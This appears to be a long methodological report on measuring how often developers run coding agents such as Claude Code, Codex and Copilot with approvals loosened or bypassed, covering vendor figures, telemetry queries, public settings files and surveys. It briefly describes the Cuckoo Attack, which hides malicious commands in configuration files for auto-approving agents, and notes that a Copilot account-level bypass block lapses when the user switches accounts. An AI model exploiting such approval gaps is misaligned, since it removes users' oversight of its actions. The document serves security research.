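Each company released data on how people handle approvals while it was promoting a model that would handle them instead. The August figures came with the decision to make auto mode the default, and Kiro's came with the launch of "Approve for me". OpenAI described its employees' rules a week after releasing Auto-review, and Cursor published its interruption figure the week it launched its own version. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had opened its case for the new mode with the problem of users approving prompts out of habit.

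A company in that position has a motive to show that manual approval is already failing. Evidence of widespread bypassing and very broad rules supports that argument. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published the number of people who stay in manual mode with a few narrow rules, which would not support it. The vendors' figures may all be accurate and still give a lopsided picture, because each vendor chooses what to measure, over what period, and which results to publish.

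Anthropic's 62% figure combines the use of bypass mode with a click that may remove only the prompts for one command. A separate figure for each would have been no higher than 62%, and the one for bypass mode would have been far more informative about risk.

Vendors also have reasons to be discreet. It is awkward for a company to disclose that a quarter of its product's sessions start with almost no checks, particularly if it sells itself on safety. 13.4% would also be an odd choice for anyone looking for the most alarming number available. The most likely bias is towards making loose settings look common, but the main evidence for that is the timing of the posts, which doesn't show how large the bias is.

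The vendors also have money at stake. Kiro charges customers for the actions it sends to the reviewing model. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for auto mode's classifier in August, so it gains nothing directly from each review. But longer runs mean more use of the product, and Anthropic promoted the mode partly by saying that Claude could work for longer without stopping. It also reported that auto-mode users at its business customers submitted about 25% more pull requests.

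This objection applies less to the February curve, because it appeared in a research report five weeks before the March article on auto mode. But the report ends with advice to policymakers, and warns that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". A company that sells agents has a stake in whether regulators accept that view. The Next Web likewise notes that every statistic in OpenAI's usage study comes from a company with a direct financial incentive to promote the product.

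Publishing on a fixed schedule would remove one of these choices. Zed, which makes a code editor, updates the figures in its *Agent Metrics* every week, whether or not it has anything to launch. The figures cover how long agents take per turn and how often they fail, but a vendor could report the share of sessions in each permission mode weekly too. Anthropic's October update to its August announcement contains no new figures on modes or rules, so readers can't tell from it how the June numbers have changed.

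### What a vendor's logs contain

Despite these problems, vendors can use their own logs to measure things that no outside source can. Most basically, they can establish the denominator by counting everyone who runs sessions, including people who have never changed a setting and so leave nothing to find in a settings file. Logs can also capture choices that disappear when a session ends, such as a bypass flag typed at launch.

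A vendor can also follow people over time, because it can connect sessions to accounts. Anthropic could plot its February curve only because it can link one person's sessions in Claude Code. It cannot reliably do this for agents that customers build on its models, where requests arrive separately, so it had to study those one tool call at a time.

Vendors can also check a model's classifications of sessions against telemetry that the product records automatically. Anthropic did this in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the economic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, after using a model to classify what each session was for. Among sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes in the telemetry. A similar comparison could test whether sessions classed as full auto-approve had settings that approved everything.

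Outside researchers have much less data than vendors. *SWE-chat (2026)*, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, had about 18,000 from 707 public repositories by September 2026. Anyone can download it and recheck the findings, which is impossible with a vendor's logs. But it includes only sessions that developers were willing to publish, so it probably leaves out people working on confidential code for an employer. Jellyfish Research has some data on that group. Its *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub activity data, but the dataset is proprietary, so other outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

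First-party logs have gaps too. The economic study and the 25% and 13.4% figures exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity", so they miss some of the least supervised work. Anthropic also acknowledges that customers may have safeguards or later human review that don't appear in its records.

Outsiders could check a vendor's figures without the vendor releasing its logs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would, among other things, monitor how well Anthropic oversees the agents on its own systems. The plan doesn't mention customers' approval settings, but an evaluator with similar access to Claude Code's usage records could split the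 62% into its two parts and state the denominator of the 43%.

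## Measuring it in an organisation's own logs

An organisation whose developers use coding agents can calculate its own figures, using whatever unit and denominator it prefers. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent for the terminal) can all send telemetry to a system that the customer runs. All four use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, and the export is off until somebody configures it. The procedure below has five steps.

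### Step 1: List the agents, versions and managed settings

The team needs a list of the machines that have an agent installed, the agent's version on each, and the managed settings in force. Device-management software is the best source for this list because it also covers machines that never send telemetry. The version matters because the default can change between versions, as Claude Code's did with v2.1.283.

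Claude Code's telemetry, when turned on, can help to check the list. From v2.1.274, Claude Code logs an event called `managed_settings_resolved` at the start of each session, which records the sources of the managed settings. If an administrator also sets `OTEL_LOG_MANAGED_SETTINGS=1`, the event includes any managed starting mode and a digest, a code computed from the whole policy. Anthropic notes that machines with the same digest run the same policy, so a machine with an unfamiliar digest needs a closer look.

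For Copilot, the team should record whether and how the organisation blocks bypass mode. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, a block tied to the user's account disappears when the user switches to an account that allows bypass mode, but a block set by device-level policy stays in place.

### Step 2: Switch on telemetry export

Claude Code exports metrics, which are running totals, and events, which describe single actions. The calculation needs events, so the administrator has to set `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` as well as `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` and the address of the collector, the server that receives the records. All three belong in managed settings. If `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` is missing there, a developer's own settings can switch events off.

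Codex reads its telemetry settings from the `[otel]` section of `config.toml`, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* tells users to put that section in their user-level file. The team should export log events rather than traces, which link the steps of a task, because OpenAI removed tool decisions from Codex's traces in March 2026. An environment variable can override Gemini CLI's `telemetry.enabled` setting.

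Administrators can centrally require Copilot users to send telemetry to a chosen collector, as GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced in July. However, the managed login token for the collector reaches only the VS Code extension. According to *Send GitHub Copilot telemetry*, a guide from the security vendor SecureAuth, its server therefore rejects records from the command-line tool, so the logs omit every terminal session but still include VS Code activity. Setting the token in the environment that launches the tool fixes this.

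GitHub also says that managed values always take precedence. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* describes an exception for the older Copilot Chat extension, where environment variables can still override managed values.

Before data collection begins, a tester should run a session in each product. The tester reads a file, approves a command once, approves another with "don't ask again", refuses a third and triggers a hook, then compares the records with what they did. The test takes a few minutes and will show any field that has changed since the vendor wrote the documentation.

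### Step 3: Collect modes and decisions

The products differ most in how well they record why a tool call ran. For each product, the table lists the event that describes a tool call and the values that distinguish the possible reasons it ran.

| Product and event | Configuration | One-off click | Lasting click | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `claude_code.tool_decision` | `source` is `config` | `source` is `user_temporary` | `source` is `user_permanent` | `source` is `hook` |
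| Codex, `codex.tool_decision` | `source` is `config` | `source` is `user`, `decision` is `approved` | `decision` is `approved_for_session`, which covers one session | No documented value |
| Gemini CLI, `gemini_cli.tool_call` | `decision` is `auto_accept` | `decision` is `accept` or `modify` | No separate value | No separate value |
| Copilot, `execute_tool` | No documented field | No documented field | No documented field | VS Code only: `github.copilot.hook.decision`, on a separate `execute_hook` record |

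Only Claude Code separates all four reasons, and even its `config` value covers saved rules, managed policy, the active permission mode, tools that are always safe, and permission granted by an earlier click in the same session. Anthropic states that the event doesn't indicate which applied. Knowing the mode at the time narrows the possibilities, since allow-rules have no effect in bypass mode. In manual mode, the team can exclude file reads by tool name, but it needs the text of the command to tell a narrow rule from a broad one. Anthropic uses the same values for Cowork, its agent for office work, although administrators configure that product's telemetry separately.

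Since March 2026, Codex has logged approvals by its reviewing model with the source `automated_reviewer`, so an analyst can separate them from approvals that came from saved configuration or human clicks. Claude Code's list of source values has no equivalent for auto mode's classifier.

A Copilot user can approve an action once, for the current location or always, but neither GitHub nor VS Code documents a field that records the choice. Such a field may still exist, since some Copilot traces include permissions, according to VS Code, and SecureAuth lists "permission outcomes" among the data it stores. The test session should show whether the version in use has one. Copilot logs `copilot_chat.edit.feedback`, but that event records whether the user kept an edit the agent had made, not whether the agent had permission to make it.

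The team also needs to know which approval mode was active at each call. This is easiest with Gemini CLI, whose *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists `approval_mode` on the startup event, an `approval_mode_switch` event, and `active_approval_mode` on every record. For Codex, *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), an independent guide, describes a `codex.conversation_starts` event that includes the approval policy and sandbox configuration.

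Claude Code logs each mode switch as `permission_mode_changed`, with `from_mode`, `to_mode` and usually a `trigger`, such as `shift_tab`. A session that stays in one mode produces no such event. The session counter's own attribute, `start_type`, only shows whether a session is new or resumed. If the starting mode doesn't appear elsewhere in the test session's records, the team can launch Claude Code through a small script that works out the mode and adds it to `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`. Claude Code then attaches that label to every event.

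### Step 4: Calculate the shares

The invented events below represent one week of Claude Code use by three developers and a build server. The team has already added a "start" row for each session.

| No. | User | Session | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | S1 | Start | `default` |
| 2 | Ana | S1 | Decision | accept, `user_temporary` |
| 3 | Ana | S1 | Mode change | `default` to `bypassPermissions` |
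| 4 | Ana | S1 | Decision | accept, `config` |
| 5 | Ana | S1 | Decision | accept, `config` |
| 6 | Ben | S2 | Start | `default` |
| 7 | Ben | S2 | Decision | accept, `user_permanent` |
| 8 | Ben | S2 | Decision | accept, `config` |
| 9 | Ben | S2 | Decision | reject, `user_reject` |
| 10 | Ben | S3 | Start | `bypassPermissions` |
| 11 | Ben | S3 | Decision | accept, `config` |
| 12 | Ben | S3 | Decision | accept, `config` |
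| 13 | Ben | S3 | Decision | accept, `config` |
| 14 | Chloe | S4 | Start | `auto` |
| 15 | Chloe | S4 | Decision | accept, `config` |
| 16 | Chloe | S4 | Decision | accept, `hook` |
| 17 | Build server | S5 | Start | `default` |
| 18 | Build server | S5 | Decision | reject, `config` |

The query follows each session in order and keeps track of its mode:

```
keep only interactive sessions from the chosen week
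sort events by session, then timestamp, then event.sequence
set every counter to 0

for each session:
    mode = starting mode
    sessions += 1
    add user to all_users
    if mode is bypassPermissions:
        bypass_sessions += 1
        add user to bypass_users
    for each later event:
        if mode change:
            mode = to_mode
        if tool decision:
            calls += 1
            if mode is bypassPermissions: bypass_calls += 1
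            if source starts with "user_": prompts += 1

user share    = size of bypass_users / size of all_users
session share = bypass_sessions / sessions
action share  = bypass_calls / calls
prompt rate   = prompts / calls
```

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User share | Ben, out of three developers | 33% |
| Session share | S3, out of four sessions | 25% |
| Action share | Events 4, 5, 11, 12 and 13, out of 11 decisions | 45% |
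| Prompt rate | Events 2, 7 and 9, out of 11 decisions | 27% |

Ana contributes to the action share but not to the user share, because she switched to bypass mode after her session started. If the team counted everyone who made at least one call in bypass mode, the user share would be 67%. Events 4 and 8 have the same source, although Ana was in bypass mode and Ben had just saved a rule.

Claude Code also logs a `tool_result` event when a call finishes, but counting these events would miss refused calls, which have no result. Event 9 would be left out, the action share would rise to 50%, and users would appear to accept every prompt.

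### Step 5: Check a sample of machines

The team should draw a random sample from the device list in step 1 rather than from the logs, since the aim is to find people who don't appear in them. It should compare the saved starting mode and allow-rules on each machine with the logs. It should also search the shell's startup file for `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, because a developer can save that flag in a shortcut without changing a settings file.

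Some differences between the file and the log don't indicate a problem. For example, if someone clicked "don't ask again" before telemetry began, the rule is in the file but the click isn't in the log.

Claude Code's session transcripts reveal who used the agent without sending telemetry. It stores them under `~/.claude/projects` and by default deletes them after 30 days. The team only needs the dates of the files, not their contents. Suppose 60 machines in the sample have transcripts from the week of the count, and six of them sent no events. If each machine has one user, the share of users missing from the logs, $m$, is about 10%. Where $p$ is the user share among people in the logs, the true share lies between two limits:

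$$(1-m)\,p \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; (1-m)\,p+m$$

With $p$ at 20%, the lower limit is 18% if none of the missing users has the setting, and the upper limit is 28% if all of them do. With only six machines, though, $m$ could plausibly be as high as 20%, which would raise the upper limit to 36%.

### Errors in the logs and how to spot them

In the logs, users who have turned telemetry off look like people who don't use the agent. An organisation can identify them by finding recent transcripts on a machine that sends no telemetry, or metrics from a machine that sends no events. If data from every terminal user of one product goes missing on the same day, the cause is more likely to be a configuration fault, such as Copilot's missing token.

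Personal accounts can show up in Claude Code's events as an unfamiliar email domain or `organization.id`. But if the organisation delivers its telemetry settings through its own Claude account, someone signed in to a personal account would probably not receive them and would send no events. Installing the settings on the machine avoids this problem. Sessions that use an API key contain no account details, only a session ID and a `user.id` that identifies the installation, so a developer with two laptops counts as two users.

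The opposite mistake is to count many people as one. Copilot's VS Code extension sends no identity by default, so administrators may add an email address to its records. SecureAuth warns that copying a single address to every machine attributes everyone's usage to one person. It considers this worse than having no address, because the result looks correct. The obvious sign is one user with hundreds of sessions and a team with none.

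Unattended jobs tend to start at the same time each night and never contain a one-off click. Codex also labels its records with a `surface`. *Codex Telemetry*, a document kept with the product's code, lists values including `cli`, `vscode` and `exec`, which marks non-interactive runs. In the example, counting the build server as a fourth user would lower the session share from 25% to 20%. Including unattended jobs can also distort the prompt rate. In Claude Code's non-interactive sessions, every call that matches a saved "don't ask again" choice has the source `user_permanent`, whereas in an interactive terminal only the call on which the user makes that choice does.

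Subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, can inflate the number of sessions. The usual sign is several "sessions" from one user that begin within seconds of each other. In Codex, a subagent's `surface` value begins with `subagent_`. Copilot's command-line tool creates an `invoke_agent` record for each user message and another for each subagent, so the number of distinct `gen_ai.conversation.id` values is a better count of sessions. In VS Code's records, `session.id` identifies an editor window, so it can't replace the conversation ID. In Claude Code, the `/clear` command gives the rest of the conversation a new `session.id`, which leaves a session with no start row.

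An update can rename a mode or change what a value means. When a mode is renamed, the count under its old name drops to zero on the new version and a new label appears. Claude Code now accepts `manual` as another name for `default`, so a query that reads settings files has to treat the two as the same mode. Claude Code logged a failed permission request as `user_reject` before v2.1.216 and now logs it as `config`, which could look on a chart as if users were refusing fewer actions. Breaking each figure down by product version exposes both problems, and the query should stop with an error on any unrecognised label.

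### Privacy and the effect of being watched

The calculation needs a code for each user, the session, the time, the product version, the mode, and the decision and its source. The products can send much more. Once telemetry is on, Gemini CLI includes the text of users' prompts unless someone sets `logPrompts` to false. Codex's `codex.tool_result` event contains an excerpt of each tool's output. Claude Code leaves out prompts and commands by default, but the `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` option adds full commands, which may contain passwords. The collector can delete these fields before it stores anything.

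The organisation can also replace each email address with a code. An ordinary hash offers little protection because it is computed from the address alone, so anyone with the staff list can compute the same codes and match them. Computing the codes with a secret key, held outside the developers' line of management, prevents this. Results for very small teams can still identify people. In a team of four, 25% is one person, and the others may know who it is.

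VS Code's guidance is to record developers' identities only with an appropriate purpose, access controls and a retention policy. Of these, the purpose affects data quality most. If developers expect a manager to see who used bypass mode, some will avoid it for a few weeks and others may move the work to a personal laptop. Both reactions lower the measured share, and the second may increase the risk the organisation wanted to measure. The team should therefore tell staff what it collects and keep the data out of performance reviews and discipline. Employment or data-protection law may also require notice or consultation.

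Starting telemetry at different times helps to detect a reaction to being monitored. The organisation could announce it and switch it on for a random half of its teams in March and the other half in April, then compare the two halves in April. If the newly monitored teams use bypass mode less, the reaction probably fades with time, and the later months give the better estimate. The comparison can't measure a reaction that lasts, because both halves know about the monitoring by April.

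## Counting settings files in public code repositories

Researchers without access to a vendor's or an employer's logs can still read the settings files that developers publish with their code. In January, the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) reported on 18,470 of Claude Code's personal project settings files (`.claude/settings.local.json`) that it had collected from public GitHub repositories. UpGuard treated each line as a separate permission and calculated the share of files that allowed each command.

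| Allow-rule | Share of files | What the agent can do without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `git add` | 32.6% | Select changes for the next commit |
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files |
| `git commit` | 24.5% | Record changes in the project's history |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send commits to GitHub |
| Python | 14.5% | Run any Python script |
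| Node.js | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| Web fetching, any site or a broad domain | 11.4% | Read pages anywhere, or across a site such as GitHub |
| `sed` | 8.2% | Edit text |
| `awk` | 5.1% | Process text |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Open a shell and run any command |

Only 1.1% of the files, or about 200, had any deny rules. Reading a file line by line can mistake a deny rule for an allow rule, because `Bash(curl:*)` looks the same in both cases. UpGuard doesn't explain how it told them apart, but because so few files had deny rules, this mistake could add at most 1.1 percentage points to any row. Ask rules could cause the same error, and UpGuard gives no figure for those.

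### From one in five files to one in five developers

UpGuard's January report switched between files and people, giving the figure for `rm` as "22.2% of files (4,101 users)". In February, UpGuard issued a press release headed "1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access". The data don't support the one-in-five claim, which *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) repeated on a trade news site a day later.

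A developer with several projects can have several of these files, so the share of files with a setting can differ from the share of developers who use it. Suppose 600 developers publish 1,000 files, with 100 of them publishing five each and 500 publishing one each. Suppose also that 200 of the files, or 20%, allow `rm`. If those 200 files belong to 40 developers who allow it in all five of their projects, 7% of developers allow `rm`. If each file belongs to a different developer, 33% do.

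The sample also leaves out most people who kept the default approval settings. According to Anthropic, installing Claude Code doesn't create a settings file. The program creates the local file the first time a user gives a standing approval, such as "don't ask again" for a shell command, or changes one of a few display options. Someone who has approved every command individually will usually have no file for UpGuard to find. If half of all users had such a file, and 22.2% of them allowed `rm`, about 11% of all users would have allowed it.

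These files also don't normally reach GitHub. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, when Claude Code creates the local file, it sets git, the version-control program, to ignore it. UpGuard acknowledges that developers usually leave such files out, and presumes that the ones in its sample stayed in because they held no credentials. Some people may also have written the file by hand, and git ignores those files only if the user configures it to. UpGuard therefore sampled people who departed from the usual practice, and it is hard to guess whether they grant their agents more or fewer permissions than other developers do.

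The phrase "unrestricted workstation access" also overstates what most of the rules allow. In manual mode, a developer who has allowed `rm` still gets a prompt when the agent wants to install a package or run a script. UpGuard's press release mentions "YOLO mode", a nickname for bypass mode, but UpGuard published no count of files that set a starting mode. UpGuard also says automatic pushes skip human review, but a project can require someone to review pushed changes before they join the main version.

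The Python, Node.js and `bash` rules come closer to supporting the headline, since each lets the agent run almost anything. UpGuard doesn't report how many files had at least one of these rules, but the share must be between 14.5%, if the rules overlapped as much as possible, and 31.5%, if no file had more than one. UpGuard could have justified saying that at least one in seven of the published files gave Claude Code nearly unlimited power to run code.

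### Why Anthropic's figure is so much higher

Anthropic reported that 43% of users had an interpreter rule in June 2026, about three times UpGuard's figure for Python. The gap is surprising because UpGuard's sample omits most people without saved rules, which should have raised its percentages.

Much of the gap could come from counting files instead of users. A person counts towards Anthropic's figure if they have an interpreter rule anywhere, while UpGuard looked at one project at a time. If each project had an independent 14.5% chance of a Python rule, a developer with four projects would have a 47% chance of at least one. In practice, someone who allows Python in one project is likely to allow it in the next, so the true effect is smaller.

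The two companies also defined the rules differently. Anthropic grouped all interpreters together, whereas UpGuard listed them separately, and UpGuard's combined share could be as high as 31.5%. Anthropic's figure apparently excludes rules that users saved by clicking, but Claude Code writes those rules to the local files that UpGuard read. Rules written by hand may be in the user's own file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, which applies to every project, and UpGuard didn't collect that file. The two figures may therefore describe largely different sets of rules.

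Five months separate the publication of UpGuard's study from Anthropic's data, and some of UpGuard's files may have been old when it downloaded them. Use of interpreter rules may have grown in that time, but growth alone would explain the gap only if use had tripled. The differences in unit and definition are more likely explanations, although the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

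### What academic studies have counted

Academic researchers have collected agent configuration files on a large scale, but most have studied the instructions in them rather than the permissions. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest academic equivalent to UpGuard's count in *Scanning the Harness*. They examined 2,660 public repositories that each contained at least two kinds of agent configuration, and counted each repository once, however many rules it had. In 67 of them (2.5%), the settings allowed every shell command or gave broad access to a program that can run other code (shells, interpreters, package runners, and utilities such as `awk` and `sed`).

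The 2.5% is low mainly because most of the repositories had no settings to examine. Among the 533 with settings or hooks, the share was 12.6%. This isn't directly comparable with UpGuard's 14.5% for Python, because the category is broader and some of the 533 have no list of allowed commands. The researchers found their repositories partly through plugin marketplaces and curated lists of agent tools, so the sample over-represents people who publicise such tools.

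Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for an agent, contained broad approvals in 101 repositories (3.8%). In Claude Code, these approvals last only until the user's next message. Adding them to the saved rules raises the total to 165 repositories (6.2%), but combines temporary permissions with lasting ones.

Kapner and colleagues also found that they had misread one common rule. UpGuard had called `find` dangerous because its `-exec` option can run any other command. According to Anthropic, however, a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't approve `-exec` or `-delete` in current versions of Claude Code. Ordinary searches need no approval anyway, so the rule adds almost nothing. Anthropic seems to have added this exception in v2.1.118, after UpGuard's study, so UpGuard's warning was probably correct at the time. Kapner and colleagues had written a second program to check their scanner,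 but it contained the same mistake, so the check missed it. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings and took 16 repositories out of the settings count.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Madatha, who works for an IT services company and proposes a product to manage these files, searched 6,145 agent configuration files for declared permissions and found them in 31, or 0.5%. Many of the files contain only instructions, where nobody would expect a permission rule, so the result doesn't mean that 99.5% of developers kept the default. Madatha also calls the parser fragile and treats the result as indicative.

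In the same study, Madatha reports that 18.75% of tracked files were exact copies of a file in another repository, or 10.1% after adjusting for forks, which are copies of a whole repository under another account. The paper presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying. But 24,436 of the 30,581 tracked files are GitHub Actions workflows, which automate tasks such as running tests, so the rate for agent settings alone could be much higher or lower. Adjusting for forks removed almost half of the duplicates, which shows how much forks can distort a count.

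*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two related datasets that start from repositories rather than settings files. The researchers began with 40,585 active repositories and kept 36,710 that belonged to real software projects. Of these, 4,738 contained agent configuration and 2,525 showed signs of Claude Code. Only 415 of the Claude Code repositories (16.4%) also had a settings file, and some of those files may have belonged to another tool. The researchers didn't analyse permissions, but they published the files and commit dates, so someone else could do that analysis.

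*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, covered 2,853 repositories with agent configuration. Its search pattern grouped shared and personal Claude Code settings files together. The study reports how many repositories had settings, but not what those settings allowed.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, propose using permission settings to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with those that supervise them closely, but don't report such a comparison. They estimate that 20% of projects with agent files exclude all of them from version control through the project's `.gitignore` file. Personal settings are probably missing from repositories much more often, because Claude Code normally excludes them through a separate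 git file on the developer's computer, which leaves no trace in the repository.

### A better sampling design

A stronger study would draw a random sample of repositories before looking for any settings, then record how many show signs of Claude Code use, including those without a settings file. The sample would need to be large, since Galster and colleagues examined at least 88 repositories for each Claude Code repository they found with a settings file. They also excluded projects with a single contributor or fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. This removes many toy projects, but a study of personal habits should include solo projects and report them separately.

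The next step is to remove forks and exact copies. Comparing hashes of the files' contents finds identical files even when their names differ. Researchers should also exclude files inside bundled third-party code. These files were the only agent configuration in 42 of the repositories that the earlier Galster study first detected. Short files that match may not be copies, because two people can independently save the same single rule for `npm test`. Reporting the results with and without duplicates would show how much duplicates affect them.

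Shared and personal settings need separate counts. A rule in `.claude/settings.json` may be one maintainer's choice for a whole team, while a rule in `settings.local.json` is usually one person's choice for themselves. If someone commits the local file, though, its rules also apply to colleagues who download the project and trust the folder. Some developers publish their user-level settings in a "dotfiles" repository, a collection of personal configuration files. These repositories belong in their own category because their settings can apply to all of a person's projects.

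Researchers should read the starting mode (`defaultMode`) as well as the rules. Project and local files can no longer start Claude Code in bypass mode, but according to Anthropic they could before v2.1.257, so a bypass setting in an old file may no longer have any effect. The `dontAsk` mode should not count as bypass mode because, despite its name, it denies actions that would have needed approval.

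How restrictive a setting is depends on the rest of the file. The project settings in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of agents doing social science, allow every shell command in accept-edits mode, but the same file denies web tools, `curl` and access to SSH keys, and turns on a sandbox. A search for broad allow-rules would rank it among the most permissive files in a sample. A careless line-by-line search would also count `curl` as allowed, because denied commands are written in the same form as allowed ones.

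`Bash(python:*)` and `Bash(python *)` are two spellings of the same rule. Claude Code now saves the one with a space when a user clicks "don't ask again", so anyone who repeated UpGuard's study and searched only for the colon would miss the newer rules and might report a decline that never happened.

Commit history can date each change, but a commit shows when someone published a rule, which may be weeks after they started using it. Madatha found that 58% of agent configuration files had only one commit, so their history shows no later changes. Since v2.1.211, Claude Code has usually kept the local settings file at the top of the repository instead of in the folder where the session started. It still reads the old file, so researchers should combine the two files rather than count the new one as another user.

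Finally, researchers should report results per author. They can group files by the person who committed them, merge that person's email addresses, and count each person once, however many projects they have. As with an organisation's own logs, researchers should replace names with codes, because UpGuard found 8,341 rules that contained a username in a file path, and some paths revealed the developer's legal name or employer.

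The invented example below shows how much these choices matter. A researcher samples 2,000 repositories, excluding forks, and finds signs of Claude Code in 400 of them. Those 400 repositories have 500 active authors and contain 60 settings files.

| What the researcher counts | Total | With an interpreter rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings files | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Files left after removing exact copies | 50 | 10 | 20% |
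| Personal files among those | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Authors of the personal files | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| All active authors in the 400 repositories | 500 | 5 | 1% |

The 21% covers only people who published a personal file, so it has the same flaw as UpGuard's denominator. The 1% covers all 500 authors, but it is a minimum because most personal files never leave the developer's computer. The true share could be far higher, and a larger sample of public repositories would not reveal it. The researcher would have to ask a random selection of the authors what their local files contain.

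## Asking users in surveys

Published surveys have relied on volunteers rather than random samples, and few have asked people which approval setting they use. The closest are a poll by Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), an academic study of how developers respond to permission prompts, and a questionnaire in a security paper.

### Stack Overflow's 60%

Stack Overflow recruited respondents through an open invitation in its blog post *Human input needed* (2026) and closed the survey on 30 April. About 1,100 people replied. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports that 60% of respondents "block agents from making unapproved system changes" and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

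Stack Overflow doesn't give the wording of the question behind the 60%, and it's unclear whether the figure is a share of all 1,100 respondents or only of the 59% (about 650 people) who used agents at work. If it is a share of agent users, it represents about 390 people, or 35% of the whole sample. If it is a share of all respondents, it represents 660 people, so it must include some who don't use agents at work and were perhaps describing their employer's rules.

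The trade press took it as a statement about employers. SecurityBrief US's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) opens by saying that most organisations limit their agents, and reports that 60% of respondents said agents "are blocked" from such changes. A developer whose company protects its production servers could agree that agents are blocked and still run bypass mode on a laptop all day.

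Even if the 60% were describing their own habits, they could be using different settings. Someone in manual mode blocks unapproved changes, and so does someone in auto mode if they count the classifier's approval. Someone in bypass mode might say the same because they have a deny rule for `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights. The figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many people kept a strict default.

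### How 107 practitioners say they handle prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to design a survey with 115 respondents. They recruited through industry contacts, LinkedIn, Bluesky, Mastodon and Reddit communities for software development and AI agents, and asked interviewees to pass the survey on. They excluded incomplete responses and anyone who failed an attention check. Just over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil.

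In response to a screening question, eight respondents said they had not noticed agents requesting permission. They skipped the questions on permissions, which left 107 respondents. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer. The survey also found that 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

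The screening question may have removed some of the most relevant users, because someone who always works in bypass mode might never have noticed an approval request. If all eight people removed were counted among those who approve by default, that group's share would rise from 20.6% to 26% (30 of 115).

None of these answers shows which setting a respondent used. A developer who accepts every prompt in manual mode approves by default but has also kept the strictest common mode. The survey also didn't record which products respondents used, so readers can't tell which default applied to them. The interviews ended in August, the month auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers, so some respondents may have been seeing far fewer prompts than a few weeks earlier.

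If the 107 had been a random sample, the usual margin of error would apply. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the number of respondents, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 22 people who approve by default, $\hat p$ is 0.206. The formula gives 0.216 ± 0.076, or about 14% to 29%.

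| Answer | Respondents out of 107 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 51 | 47.7% | 38% to 57% |
| Have become less careful over time | 36 | 33.6% | 25% to 43% |
| Refuse blanket permission | 24 | 22.4% | 16% to 31% |
| Approve by default | 22 | 20.6% | 14% to 29% |

Only two people separate the last two rows, so the survey can't establish which group is larger among developers in general.

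### Auto-approval in the Cuckoo Attack paper

In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked users of code editors with built-in agents how often they turned on "auto-approve" (always, sometimes or never, for example) and for which tasks. They asked because they had designed an attack that hides malicious commands in configuration files, and it is hardest to notice when this setting lets the agent act without confirmation. They found participants through professional networks and online forums.

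Sixty-four people used the feature. The paper gives the sample size as 124 in the main text and 112 in the appendix, so the share is either 52% or 57%. The 64 presumably include people who answered "sometimes" and might include people who auto-approved only file edits. The paper also reports that more than 31% turned the feature on for long automated tasks.

Of the 64 users, 49 (76.6%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 85%) understood the risks, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might continue using auto-approval. If this holds more widely, better warnings would do little to reduce auto-approval, because most people who use it already know the risks. The users answered before Claude Code had an auto mode, so they didn't have that alternative.

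### Larger surveys, and one that never took place

Several larger surveys in 2026 covered related subjects. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 103 questions and drew 30,903 responses. Its overview of the results covers trust in AI output but not approval modes. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers what share of their code agents generate. The answers don't show which approval settings developers use, because someone whose agents generate all their code could still approve every edit by hand.

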